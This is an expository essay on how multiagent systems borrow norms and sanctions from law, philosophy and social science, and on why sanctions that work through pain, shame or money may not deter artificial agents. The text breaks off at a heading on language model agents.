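# Norms for artificial agents: what they borrow from human institutions, and which human sanctions fail on machines

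## Norms, sanctions and agents that can disobey

An artificial agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, and a multiagent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Examples include trading programs in an electronic market and sensor nodes that pass readings to each other. Researchers who build these systems often govern them with norms, and take much of their thinking about norms from law, philosophy and the social sciences. Human societies enforce their norms with prison, fines, blame and banishment. Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2009), in *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement*, doubted that all of these measures influence artificial agents, but noted that such agents, like humans, need others to reach their goals.

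Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007), following the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, call an agent autonomous if it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions. An agent can "choose" in this sense without having feelings or a conscious will.

A file-sharing network makes a convenient example. Each member runs an agent on its own computer, and the agents fetch files directly from one another, with no central store. The network has a norm: those who download must also share. An agent that downloads without sharing gets the same files and saves the bandwidth that uploads would have cost it. If a few agents behave this way the others hardly notice, but if most do, there is little left to download. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues describe the same structure in general terms. The community does best when both parties to an interaction abide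 by the norm and worst when both violate it, yet a single agent may gain from a violation. Without that temptation, they remark, nobody would need enforcement. (They also mention file sharing as an application, though their norm is a different one: no file may exceed 100 MB.)

A norm is a rule about what agents ought or ought not to do, which they are able to break. Because agents can break them, norms differ from facts about what a program can do. They also differ from conventions, which *Engineering the emergence of norms*, by Haynes, Luck and colleagues, describes as stable patterns of behaviour that carry no obligation. An agent that departs from a convention suffers only the natural consequences. The data format used in the file-sharing network is a convention, since an agent that uses another format fails to connect. An agent that refuses to share suffers no such natural setback, so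 other agents have to punish it, and for Haynes and colleagues this risk of punishment is what marks a norm. They also quote the political scientist Robert Axelrod, for whom a norm exists to a greater or lesser extent, depending on how often people follow it and how often they punish those they see breaking it.

### Three routes to compliance

Bench-Capon's *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* uses a story from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit to set out how a designer can get agents to follow a norm that they would gain by breaking. Two machine gunners must delay an enemy until reinforcements arrive. If both run, the enemy wins and captures them. If only one runs, he escapes unharmed, and the other delays the enemy for long enough but dies. If both stay, they delay the enemy and may survive. Each gunner wants most to avoid death, then to avoid capture. Each is better off running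 whatever his comrade does, so both run, which is a poor result for them and for the army.

The army can chain the gunners to their guns. It can shoot deserters, so that running can no longer end in escape or capture and staying is the gunners' only chance of survival. Or it can train soldiers to value loyalty to their comrades and the honour of the regiment, so that they no longer wish to run.

All of these have counterparts in the file-sharing network. The designer can write the software so that downloads do not start unless sharing is switched on; this is regimentation, which means making a violation impossible, so that no sanction is needed. The members can slow down or cut off agents that do not share, which is a sanction. Or someone can give the agents a different objective, one that counts files served as well as files fetched. (An agent's objective is whatever its choices in fact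 pursue, and talk of what an agent "wants" means no more than this.)

Bench-Capon compares regimentation, sanctions and changes of objective on a diagram of states, with arrows for the actions that lead from one state to the next. Regimentation deletes an arrow. A sanction keeps every arrow but adds states in which the violator has been punished, and an agent who punishes it. A change of objective also keeps every arrow, but changes the value that the agent attaches to following them.

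### When regimentation is out of reach

Regimentation, which makes violations impossible, is easier for software engineers than for legislators. An electronic institution can grey out the forbidden items in a menu, as Bench-Capon observes, whereas an army presumably cannot lawfully chain soldiers to their guns. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues built both regimentation and sanctions into a programming language, described in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*. Their example is a simulated railway station with one passenger, who can enter the platform, buy a ticket and board a train. If the passenger stands on the platform without a ticket, that is a violation and brings a fine of 10 euros. Being on the train without a ticket carries a special mark, and the language does not execute any action whose result would bear that mark, so the passenger cannot board without a ticket.

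This works because the program that enforces the norms also observes every action and computes its effect on the shared environment. In an open system, an enforcer can rarely do all of this. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, call a system open when outsiders do not know how its members work inside, when the members need not share an idea of what is good for the whole, and when nobody can predict their behaviour. Artikis and Pitt (2008), in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, add that different parties develop the members and give them conflicting goals, so some will fail to conform and others will choose not to. They list peer-to-peer networks as one example.

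Suppose the file-sharing network's official software refuses to download unless the user has opened a folder for sharing. A member can rewrite the software on her own machine to remove the check, or keep the check and fill the folder with junk. The designer never sees the altered code. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues distinguish systems by whether the designer can stop forbidden actions before they happen. The designer can do so if every interaction passes through a trusted component or if someone has verified the agents' code beforehand. In other systems, which their work addresses, only the agent controls its actions, so enforcement has to come afterwards, through sanctions or rewards. The file-sharing network could prevent violations by running every transfer through a central server, but its members would then depend on whoever ran the server, and the network would lose the direct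 exchange that defined it.

Some research on multiagent systems does not address disobedience. In their survey, Artikis and Pitt discuss a well-known line of work on "social laws", restrictions that a designer fixes in advance so that agents can pursue their plans without interfering with each other. The predictions of that work hold provided that every agent obeys, but Artikis and Pitt object that members of open systems often will not.

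Designers also have reasons to leave violations possible where they could rule them out. Haynes and colleagues worry that strict control wastes agents' ability to solve problems the designer did not foresee. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, argue that norms are general directives that cannot cover every case or avoid every conflict with other norms, and that a violation sometimes serves the system better than compliance. An agent that stops sharing for a day because its connection is failing might be such a case. Artikis and Sergot also cite the concern that a rigid system may discourage agents from joining, and they point out that the device that blocks violations can break down. Regimentation can still be useful, but for these reasons the designer of an open system needs something else as well.

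Changing the agents' objectives runs into much the same obstacle, because the network's designer does not write them. The designer can, however, make good behaviour easier. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest that the builder of an information-sharing network give away a ready-made agent with the desired enforcement behaviour, so that anyone who wants a different kind has to program it. Most members will probably not bother, but those with the most to gain from cheating will, and the network will have only sanctions to use against them.

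### The deterrence condition

A sanction is a response to an agent violating or following a norm, meant to promote compliance. It can be a penalty or a reward. A penalty deters an agent when the agent complies because it expects to lose more than it would gain from a violation.

Bench-Capon gives the reasoning in words. If the penalty is certain, the subject obeys; if it is certain not to come, the subject violates; and in between, the subject weighs the benefit of violation against the risk. An authority that catches only some violators must therefore set a larger penalty than one that catches them all. In symbols, let *g* be the gain from a violation, *p* the chance of detection and *L* the loss that follows detection. An agent that violates can expect *g* − *p* × *L*. An agent that complies gets neither the gain nor the loss, which comes to zero. So the agent complies when

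*p* × *L* ≥ *g*

where at exact equality it is indifferent and, let us say, complies. The condition assumes that the agent keeps its gain even when caught, that it has a fair idea of *p*, and that it cares about the average outcome and not about risk as such.

Suppose that an agent in the file-sharing network aims to complete as many downloads as possible, that the bandwidth it saves by not sharing allows 10 extra downloads a week (*g* = 10), and that the other members detect a non-sharer with probability 0.25 (*p* = 0.25). The penalty must then be at least 10 / 0.25 = 40 downloads. With a penalty of 30 downloads, the expected loss is only 7.5, so the agent still gains 2.5 downloads on average by not sharing. The necessary penalty rises to 100 downloads if the chance of detection drops to 0.1, and falls to 10 if every violation is detected.

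All three quantities are in units of the agent's own objective, so a penalty that works on people can fail on a program. Suppose the network only publishes a list of members who do not share. A human member might be ashamed to appear on it. The agent's objective is the number of completed downloads, which the list does not reduce, so *L* = 0 and *p* × *L* is zero for every value of *p*. Better monitoring therefore does not help, and neither does a longer or harsher list. If other members read the list and refuse to serve the agents on it, those agents are deterred by the lost downloads rather than by shame.

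A penalty can also matter indirectly. If an agent pays for bandwidth from a budget, a fine that empties the budget loses it downloads, even if money is not part of its objective. *L* is zero when the penalty has no effect on the objective, either directly or through the means of achieving it. A fine may also lead the agent's operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and answers for it, to reprogram it. In that case the fine has changed human behaviour, and the agent would have carried on as before with its old objective.

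Artikis and Sergot encountered a version of the zero-loss problem while writing rules for NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital goods. Their rules forbid a merchant to send a customer more than a handful of unsolicited price quotes, and deduct a fine from the merchant's bank account for each forbidden quote. But the rules deduct the fine only if the account can cover it, so a merchant without funds could keep sending quotes at no cost. Their remedy is to suspend a merchant once its count of such quotes to any one customer reaches 100. While suspended, it can make no contracts and no customer can accept its quotes, whether or not it has money in its account.

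Even a penalty that works against an agent's objective deters the agent only if it anticipates the penalty. Dastani and colleagues state that they do not assume the agents in their system can reason about its norms. The railway station still fines every passenger caught on the platform without a ticket, but a passenger whose program takes no account of the fine walks onto the platform just as it would without the rule.

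### The claim about pain, embarrassment and money

In the related-work section of a paper published online in October 2009 and in print in 2010, Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues write that some research on artificial systems builds on human enforcement techniques. Not all of these techniques carry over, they write, because artificial agents "do not feel pain, embarrassment, and usually do not care for money". They also see a similarity to humans, in that artificial agents are "somewhat gregarious since they need other agents to achieve their goals".

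By the passage's account, *L* in the deterrence condition is always zero for penalties that work through pain or embarrassment, and usually zero for fines. Exclusion would have a positive *L* for an agent that needs other agents, because losing its partners means losing some of what it was built to obtain. That loss may still be too small to deter violations, since exclusion has to satisfy *p* × *L* ≥ *g* like any other penalty. The passage does not specify how large the loss is or how often violators are detected.

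The paper cites no evidence for its claims about pain, embarrassment and money, and its experiments do not test them. It treats agents as "black boxes", states that it does not aim to find out what might motivate them, and leaves the design of incentives to later work. Its model of ostracism, in which members of a network refuse to deal with violators, therefore measures how many violations occur under different patterns of behaviour, but not whether any agent obeys a norm to avoid losing its partners.

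Whether an agent gives weight to money depends on its objective, which an outsider cannot inspect without access to the code. Even in an open system, though, the outsider can test each penalty separately, by attaching a fine to a violation and seeing whether violations become rarer, then doing the same with public blame or exclusion.

It also conflicts with a more hopeful view from the same period. Boella and colleagues held that formal sanctions are not always necessary, because "social blame and spontaneous exclusion" of those who do not conform are often enough. Their main examples were virtual communities such as Second Life and multiplayer games, where people control many of the characters and can feel the blame. If Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues are right, exclusion can still work when programs replace the players, but blame works only where it leads other agents to stop dealing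 with the offender.

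## What norm research took from law, philosophy and social science

In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) described their field as an example of the use of sociological theory in multiagent systems, and more broadly of the ties between agent research and philosophy, economics and law. A symposium they organised on the field in April 2005 drew papers from social scientists, computer scientists and logicians. They wrote that the need for concepts such as norms was by then well established.

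Their main reason was a problem that sociology and multiagent research share. Sociologists study how individual behaviour adds up to the behaviour of a society, and designers of multiagent systems want the whole to run efficiently while each agent keeps its autonomy. Central control threatens that autonomy. As alternatives, they list rules built into the agents and forms of coordination in which agents learn norms. They also thought norms might be essential for artificial agents that collaborate with people, because norms are a key element of human social intelligence.

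Criado Pacheco, in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, gives a more practical reason. The members of an open system need to be regulated, and sociologists, philosophers and lawyers had already analysed how norms do this among people. The computer scientist David Hales made the same case for peer-to-peer networks in a slide that Villatoro and Andrighetto reused in a talk. No peer controls everything, performance results from interactions, and people are ultimately in control. Hales concluded that "we should steal what we can!" from sociology and economics, which have studied such systems.

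These arguments support some borrowings better than others. If an analysis of free riding depends only on who gains what from which action, it applies to a program as well as to a fisherman. If agents buy and sell for people, those people will want contracts that a court would recognise. But some human institutions work because of what people feel, and neither argument is a reason to expect them to work on a program.

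### From philosophy: obligation, "counts as" and convention

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Criado Pacheco traces it to Leibniz, who in 1671 noticed that these notions behave rather like necessity and possibility. Ernst Mally published the first formal system in 1926, but it had absurd theorems, including that whatever ought to be the case is the case. Georg Henrik von Wright produced the first viable system in 1951.

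In modern notation, O*s* means that *s* ought to be the case. *s* is permitted when not-*s* is not obligatory, and forbidden when not-*s* is obligatory. Later logicians interpreted these formulas using possible worlds, so that O*s* is true when *s* holds in every ideal world. The actual world need not be ideal, so *s* can be obligatory without being true, whereas anything necessary is true.

Software designers needed to separate what an agent ought to do from what it does. Let *s* stand for "agent A shares its files". A conventional specification would list *s* as a condition that always holds, so it would not cover the case where A stops sharing. In deontic logic, O*s* ("A ought to share its files") and not-*s* can both be true, and together they describe a violation. Boella and colleagues quote the computer scientists John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, who complained in 1993 that specifications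 often just ruled out illegal behaviour, although it is very important to be able to specify what should happen when it occurs.

The logic has trouble, however, with precisely those rules that come into force after a violation. Suppose that the file-sharing network has three rules. Agents ought to share. It ought to be that an agent which shares does not report itself as a non-sharer. If an agent does not share, it ought to report itself. Write *r* for "A reports itself", and suppose that A does not share:

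1. O*s*
2. O(*s* → not-*r*)
3. not-*s* → O*r*
4. not-*s*

Lines 1 and 2 together yield O(not-*r*), while lines 3 and 4 yield O*r*. A therefore ought to report itself and ought not to, even though the rules seem sensible. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963. The puzzle matters for enforcement because a sanction, too, ought to happen only if somebody has broken a norm. Some of the programming languages that researchers later wrote for norms avoid it by recording whether each obligation is active, fulfilled or unfulfilled.

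Norm research also borrowed the constitutive rule from the philosopher John Searle. It has the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper, for example, counts as money as long as the members of a society accept it as money. In Criado Pacheco's example, a situation in which students have to solve exercises privately counts as an exam, and only then does the ban on talking during exams apply. In software, constitutive rules connect the events that a program can record with the terms in which people state norms. No log contains an event called "sharing", so the file-sharing network needs a rule about what counts as sharing. If opening a folder counts, a member can comply by opening one full of junk, but she can't if only uploading a requested and undamaged file counts. The obligation to share is the same under either rule. In Searle's account, institutional facts rest on collective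 acceptance, but in a program they can rest instead on a line of code that the enforcing agents run.

The philosopher David Lewis contributed the idea of convention. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, in *Monitoring norms*, cite him among the philosophers who study conventions as unplanned solutions to recurring coordination problems. In the file-sharing network, an agent does best with whatever data format most of the others use, so a small majority for one format tends to grow until nearly every agent uses it. Multiagent systems researchers have run many computational experiments on how such patterns emerge. Nicholas Jennings used "convention" differently in an influential 1993 article, to mean an agent's policies about when to reconsider its own commitments. Dastani and colleagues compare these policies to personal norms.

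### From law: powers, contracts and consistent rules

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot proposed in 1993 that "law, computer systems, and many other kinds of organisational structure" are normative systems. In such systems, norms prescribe how agents ought to behave, what they may do and what rights they have, but agents can fail to comply. A library with borrowing rules would qualify, as would the railway station program described earlier, which fines passengers without tickets.

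The comparison works at a high level of abstraction but leaves out a lot. *Normative Systems*, a paper on the policies of information systems, quotes the same passage and then adopts what lawyers call a formalistic approach. Because machines will execute the policies, it treats laws as pure logical statements whose meaning does not depend on political, sociological or moral considerations. A program that applies a rule as written cannot consider the rule's purpose, as a human judge can, unless someone has also encoded that purpose.

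A designer can check a set of formal rules for three properties before any agent runs. The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin set out these properties in 1971, and Criado Pacheco summarises them. A complete system has enough norms to settle every case, an independent one has no redundant norms, and a coherent one has no norms that contradict each other in the same case. If one rule of the file-sharing network requires every member to upload five files a week and another forbids uploads over a mobile connection, the rules are incoherent for a member who has only a mobile connection.

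Lawyers also distinguish being able or allowed to do something from having the power to do it. Anyone can pronounce two people married, but the words change the couple's legal status only if the speaker holds the right office. Jones and Sergot later gave a formal account of this institutional power. A constitutive rule can express such a power. In the file-sharing network, for example, the message "A is suspended" counts as a suspension if it comes from a moderator and otherwise has no effect. A designer can also withdraw powers as a penalty, as in Artikis and Sergot's NetBill rules, where suspension takes away a merchant's power to make contracts.

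Researchers borrowed from contracts a way to handle norms that bind only the parties who agreed to them. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues review several versions in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*. In a 2002 design by Aspassia Daskalopulu and colleagues, each party keeps a diagram of the contract's possible states and the obligations in each. When the parties disagree about whether one of them has fulfilled an obligation, they present evidence to an arbitrator agent, which weighs it and proposes a way back to the normal course of the agreement. If no way back exists, the agreement ends, and litigation over damages may follow. Henrique Lopes Cardoso and Eugénio Oliveira relied instead on fines, which a central authority raises when the number of violations exceeds a threshold and lowers when violations are rarer.

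Much of this came through the field of artificial intelligence and law, which had set out to model legal reasoning so that computers could analyse legal systems. According to Criado Pacheco, that field inspired early work on norms for agents, and its researchers later looked to multiagent systems for new applications. Bench-Capon found that artificial intelligence and law had somewhat neglected the design of norms, and he borrowed techniques from multiagent research to study it.

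### From social science: commons and markets

Many sociologists' definitions of a norm refer to people's expectations and reactions. In a 1965 article that both Boella and colleagues and Criado Pacheco use, Jack Gibbs named three elements: a shared judgement of how people ought to behave, a shared expectation of how they will behave, and particular reactions to what they do, including sanctions. Criado Pacheco treats the reactions as optional. She also quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who held that other people's approval and disapproval sustain social norms, along with "feelings of embarrassment, anxiety, guilt and shame" at the prospect of breaking them. When she classifies norms for agent societies, she writes that mechanisms such as ostracism and recrimination enforce social norms, but she doesn't mention feelings.

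Social scientists have also described where informal sanctions work. Dastani and colleagues report that retaliation and stigma are generally effective in small groups whose members meet repeatedly, know who the others are and can easily watch what they do. A village has these features, but a file-sharing network with a million members, most of whom will never deal with each other twice, has none of them unless someone builds a substitute, such as a shared record of past conduct.

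Elinor Ostrom's work appealed to norm researchers because she had studied groups that govern themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, and drew eight design principles from those that had lasted. They include clear boundaries on who may use the resource, rules that fit local conditions, a say for users in changing the rules, monitors who answer to the users, and cheap ways of settling disputes. Another principle is graduated sanctions, under which the penalty depends on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence, and the first penalty is often mild. Ostrom thought people follow rules as long as they believe most others do too. For such people, a small fine is a reminder to comply, and it reassures everyone else that the rules are being enforced.

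Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis turned six of the eight principles into logical axioms in 2012, so that a program could apply them to a resource shared by artificial agents. The structure of the rules transfers easily, but whether a mild first penalty still makes sense depends on the agents. The file-sharing agent from before gains 10 downloads for each week in which it does not share, and has a 0.25 chance of detection each week. If the first detection brings only a warning and the next brings a loss large enough to deter it, a calculating agent will start to share only after the warning. That takes four weeks on average, in which the agent gains 40 downloads. A warning helps if an agent broke the rule by mistake or did not know it, but it does not deter a calculating agent from breaking the rule before it is warned.

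Norm researchers also took markets as a model. The economist Douglass North described institutions as the rules of the game in a society, and in the late 1990s Pablo Noriega and other researchers near Barcelona applied the idea to a computer version of the fish auction at Blanes, a Catalan port. This work led to a general design, the electronic institution, which divides an activity into scenes such as registration, bidding and payment. In each scene, a protocol fixes which role may send which message next. An outside agent can communicate only through a component of the institution called a governor. The governor passes on only the messages the protocol allows, so an unregistered buyer cannot bid, however it is programmed.

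This is mostly regimentation, and it depends on a trusted component between every agent and the market. In later designs, such components could also apply sanctions. Nardin and colleagues describe one by Roberto Centeno and others, in which the component attached to each agent adapts penalties and rewards to that agent and to the state of the system. They point out that this requires knowing what is good for the system as a whole, which is seldom possible when the participants have different aims.

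### One norm written out in full

The norm "those who download must also share" is clear enough for a human reader. To enforce it, a program needs to know who is bound, what they must do, by when, and what follows if they do not. NPL(s), a language that Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, developed, has a place for each of these. In its notation the norm could look like this:

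```
shared(A) :- served(A,N) & N >= 5 .

norm n1: downloaded(A)
   -> obligation(A, member(A), shared(A), '7 days')
   if unfulfilled: sr1(A) .

sanction-rule sr1(A): not connection_failed(A)
   -> sanction(A, cut_off) .

norm n2: sanction(A, cut_off) & days_since(A,D) & D < 14 & requests(A,B)
   -> obligation(B, true, refused(B,A), '1 minute') .
```

The first line is a constitutive rule that counts serving at least five files as sharing. *Served* means the number of requested, undamaged files an agent has uploaded since its obligation began. Norm n1 requires any agent A that has downloaded something to share within seven days. If A misses the deadline, the obligation is unfulfilled and the program applies sanction rule sr1, which cuts A off unless its connection has failed. Norm n2 specifies the cutoff. For 14 days, any member B that receives a request from A must refuse it within a minute.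 An agent that would otherwise fetch 20 files a week loses 40, which is just enough to deter it on the figures used earlier.

Writing the norm out formally exposes gaps that are easy to miss in the English sentence. The condition *member(A)* means that the obligation lapses if A leaves the network, so A could download for six days, leave, and return a week later. The designer could close this gap by applying the sanction rule to lapsed obligations as well, which the language permits. Norm n2 also has no sanction of its own, so B faces no penalty for serving A.

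Yan and colleagues address a gap of this second kind in their own example. An agent called alice has three seconds to reach a certain state, and if she fails, another agent, bob, has two seconds to fine her. If bob fails to do so, he is removed from the system. The example is only an illustration, but its final penalty, unlike a fine, would also affect an agent without money.

Earlier languages either represented a sanction as one more obligation or made it part of the norm. Yan and colleagues wrote separate rules for sanctions so that the response to a violation can depend on the circumstances, as it does here for an agent whose connection has failed. Their agents are conventional programs, and they tried the language on a production automation system. If a large language model produces an agent's choices, the designer can put the norm in the prompt as an English sentence. Whoever enforces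 it still has to decide what counts as sharing, when the week ends and who refuses whom.

### Classifications of sanctions

Two borrowed or adapted lists of sanctions recur in the field. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Eric Rasmusen distinguished six types for people in 1999. Philippe Pasquier and colleagues proposed four types for artificial agents in 2005, and also distinguished sanctions by whether they are rewards or penalties and whether the target is aware of them. The last column of the table adds what a violator must have before each sanction can leave it worse off, since neither list is sorted that way.

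| Type | Example in the file-sharing network | What the violator must have |
|---|---|---|
| **Posner and Rasmusen** | | |
| Automatic | An agent opens too many connections and slows its own downloads | None of the three: the act itself sets back its objective |
| Guilt | It feels bad about not sharing, though nobody else knows | A feeling |
| Shame | It feels bad because others now think less of it | A feeling |
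| Informational | By not sharing it reveals that it is short of capacity, and others avoid it | A relationship |
| Bilateral costly | One member uses its own bandwidth to slow the agent down | A resource |
| Multilateral costly | Many members refuse its requests | A relationship |
| **Pasquier and colleagues** | | |
| Automatic | As above | None of the three |
| Material | It loses part of its download allowance | A resource |
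| Social | Members lower its rating and choose other partners | A relationship |
| Psychological | As for guilt and shame | A feeling |

If artificial agents feel neither guilt nor shame, two of Posner and Rasmusen's six types of sanction and one of Pasquier's four have no effect on them. The others may still work, though not always in the same form. In a bilateral sanction, where one person punishes another, the penalty can be a blow, which works through pain. Such a sanction can affect a program only by taking away something it uses.

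Nardin and colleagues reviewed these lists and others from law and sociology in 2016. Because they count only reactions as sanctions, they drop Posner and Rasmusen's automatic and informational types. An agent that slows its own downloads has suffered a consequence, but nobody has reacted to it. Their own typology describes every sanction along six dimensions:

- **Purpose:** punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance (showing the target how to comply) or enablement (giving it the chance or the means to comply).
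- **Issuer:** formal if a recognised authority establishes it, otherwise informal.
- **Locus:** self-directed if the agent that applies the sanction also receives it, otherwise other-directed.
- **Mode:** direct, like a fine, or indirect, like gossip that leads others to avoid the target.
- **Polarity:** positive or negative.
- **Discernability:** whether the target can easily notice the sanction.

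The running example is a group of neighbours who sell solar power together. Mary neglects to service her panel, it breaks down, and the group has too little energy to earn a better price. Her partners can ask her for compensation, advise her to have the panel serviced, trust her less, or tell others that she is unreliable. They can also do nothing, because she has always been conscientious and hardware sometimes fails.

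The list of purposes is useful for artificial agents because incapacitation, guidance and enablement change what an agent can do and do not depend on it caring about a loss. If an agent fails to share because its firewall blocks incoming requests, instructions for opening the right port may solve the problem if the agent or its operator can follow them. Discernability matters for deterrence because an agent whose requests quietly go unanswered loses downloads but may not connect the loss with its failure to share, in which case the loss gives it no reason to change.

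However, none of the six dimensions specifies whether a sanction works through a feeling, a resource or a relationship. When Nardin and colleagues apply the typology to Posner and Rasmusen's list, guilt and shame receive identical descriptions, and so do the two costly types. The two pairs differ only in locus. Locus does not isolate feelings either, because "self-directed" covers both Mary's blaming herself and her partners' reducing their trust in her, which is a change in the partners. A program can easily lower a trust score, but it can blame itself in a way that affects its choices only if somebody has programmed it to. Pasquier's shorter list is the better guide to which sanctions carry over to machines.

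### What the field left behind

Software used a narrower range of sanctions than law and the social sciences described. In the multiagent systems that Nardin and colleagues surveyed, a designer typically chose one category, such as fines or reputation, and the agents could use no other. Some systems allowed several categories but applied them automatically. Agents could not easily decide to forgive an offender, as Mary's neighbours did. By contrast, Nardin and colleagues cite experiments by Michael Petersen and others in which people based the severity of a sanction on the seriousness of the offence, while the offender's value to them influenced whether they sanctioned at all.

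Some researchers kept blame but used it to inform agents about norms. Villatoro and Andrighetto contrast plain punishment, which only imposes a penalty, with a sanction that also signals that the conduct broke a norm. In their account, scolding and indignation draw people's attention to the norm and to the fact that others are watching. Their simulated agents keep a measure of how important a norm seems to be in their group and adjust it according to what they see others do. Nardin and colleagues report that penalties with such a signal produced more compliance than penalties without one. So blame can affect a program that feels nothing if its designer has made it treat blame as information about the norm, but without that component, only the penalty would affect it.

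Psychology had less influence than logic or law. Most agents that reason about norms follow the belief-desire-intention model, in which a program keeps separate records of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. Researchers usually added norms to this model as an extra input or a filter, and made little use of what psychologists had found about how people learn and obey them. BOID, one of the designs that Yan and colleagues review, adds obligations to beliefs, desires and intentions, and uses a fixed ranking to resolve conflicts between them. An agent that ranks obligations above desires counts as socially responsible, and one with the opposite ranking as selfish. Other designs delete forbidden actions from the agent's options. Such agents comply because of their design, and a threat of punishment would not make them more compliant.

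One exception was a paper at the 2005 symposium by Christian von Scheve and others, which examined how emotion helps maintain and enforce norms and outlined how an agent design might use this. Criado Pacheco's own agents also include an emotional term when calculating their willingness to comply, alongside terms for interest and expectation. Her thesis explains that an open system cannot rely on this because the platform has no access to the agents' internal states. It therefore cannot give them beliefs or goals and has to control them from outside.

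## Why pain and embarrassment do not deter most artificial agents

A sanction can fail even on someone who would hate to suffer it. A driver who has not seen the speed limit does not slow down for it, however much he dislikes fines. So a lack of feeling is only part of the reason why human sanctions fail on machines. For a sanction to deter an agent, the agent has to meet four conditions when it decides whether to break a norm:

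- Foresight: it expects that a sanction may follow.
- Cost: the sanction would set back its objective.
- Connection: it expects the sanction to depend on what it does.
- Continuity: it is the same agent when the sanction falls, or at least its present choice takes that later loss into account.

The deterrence condition *p* × *L* ≥ *g* takes connection and continuity for granted. Suppose that the file-sharing network sometimes makes mistakes, and penalises an agent that does share with probability *q*. Sharing then lowers the agent's risk only from *p* to *q*, and the agent complies when

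(*p* − *q*) × *L* ≥ *g*

If an agent gains 10 downloads by not sharing and has a 0.25 chance of being caught, a penalty of 40 downloads is just enough to offset the gain. If the network also wrongly penalises sharers with probability 0.05, sharing saves the agent only (0.25 − 0.05) × 40 = 8 downloads on average, and the penalty has to rise to 50. An agent that sees no connection between its conduct and the penalty in effect treats the two probabilities as equal, so no penalty is large enough to deter it.

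A lack of continuity instead reduces *L*, the loss from the sanction. A 14-day cutoff would lose the agent 40 downloads. If the operator will replace the agent halfway through, and the agent's objective covers only its own downloads, it would lose only 20, and the expected loss falls to 5.

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) quotes Peter Asaro's argument that deterrence makes sense only for moral agents that can recognise how their own options resemble the choices for which others have been punished. That describes deterrence by example. A published rule can deter without any example, and it can deter a program that calculates its losses even if the program is not a moral agent. But Asaro is right that the agent must recognise its own act as one of the kind that brings a sanction, which is easier with some rules than with others. Abbott and Sarch point out that it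 is simpler to program a self-driving car never to run a red light than to program it never to do so except in unspecified emergencies.

### Scripted agents

A scripted agent follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Abbott and Sarch describe Random Darknet Shopper, a program in an art project that received 100 dollars in bitcoin each week to buy something from an online marketplace and have it sent to a Swiss gallery. In 2015 the program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police took it into custody along with its purchases. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy. Nothing in this account suggests that the program could represent the police or foresee being seized, so the threat of custody could not have changed what it bought, whether or not it could feel anything.

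The script's programmer could have added foresight by making the script look up the penalty for each item, multiply it by the chance of being caught, and skip the item if the result were too high. The script would then respond to any penalty included in the calculation, such as a smaller budget, but pain is not included. If the programmer subtracted 40 points for an event called "pain", the script would avoid that event, but it would do the same whatever the event were called.

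A blow can still deprive a robot of something it uses, such as working time if the blow bends its arm, and a robot that plans ahead might behave well to avoid that loss.

Shame would require a more complex agent, one with some record of others' opinions of it and an objective that a bad opinion directly sets back. Guilt is even less useful to an enforcer because the offender imposes it on itself, by its own standards. The other members of the file-sharing network can't impose it on an agent whose code they did not write.

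### Learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent seems to be an exception. It receives a number called a reward after each action and adjusts its choices to collect more reward. A negative reward makes it less likely to repeat the action, much as a burn makes a child less likely to touch the stove again. If pain is anything that has this effect, the agent has something like pain, and punishment works on it.

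A penalty does work on a learning agent, but only after the agent has incurred it. Suppose a learner in a file-sharing network keeps one estimate of what a week of sharing is worth and another for a week without sharing. Each week it chooses the option with the higher estimate, then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. Sharing brings 0. Not sharing brings 10, less 60 if the network detects it. The chance of detection is 0.25, so the expected penalty is 0.25 × 60 = 15, which exceeds the gain of 10 and would deter an agent that calculated it in advance.

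Both estimates start at zero, and the learner happens to begin by not sharing. If the network doesn't detect this until the fourth week, the estimate for not sharing first climbs to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. In the fourth week, the reward is 10 − 60 = −50 and the estimate drops to about −2.56, so the learner shares from the fifth week on.

The penalty was in force for the first three weeks but had no influence on the learner. Announcing a penalty of 600 would not have changed its behaviour, because the learner had no access to the announcement. If the operator ends training after the third week, the agent never shares, whatever the network does to it, but if training ends after the fifth, the agent always shares, even if the network abolishes the penalty the next day.

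A negative reward in training is a learning signal that changes how the agent will choose from then on, whereas a deterrent works on an agent that already takes expected losses into account. An observer can distinguish learning from deterrence by announcing a new penalty while the agent is not learning. If violations become rarer before anyone has received the penalty, the agent anticipates it.

Training can also produce an agent that changes its behaviour when a penalty is announced, before the penalty is applied. If the learner receives the current penalty as an input and trains under many different penalties, it can learn to share when the penalty is high and to stop sharing when it is low. But it may not respond this way to kinds of sanction that it never encountered in training.

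Negative reward is also an unreliable substitute for pain in an open system, because the agent's operator decides what counts as reward. The network cannot set that reward and can only refuse the agent's requests. Refusal changes the agent's behaviour only if the operator's reward counts completed downloads and the agent is still learning or has learned to anticipate the refusal.

Bryson (2016) draws a similar distinction in a post on whether machines could be legal persons. She argues that a legal person must care about the sanctions that the justice system can use against it. Up to now, these have been things that individuals find aversive, such as the loss of time or social status, rather than direct "joystick" manipulation. Adjusting a program's parameters until it behaves is much closer to direct manipulation. It may well be the better way to control a program, but it requires access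 that most enforcers lack.

### Language model agents and the question of feeling

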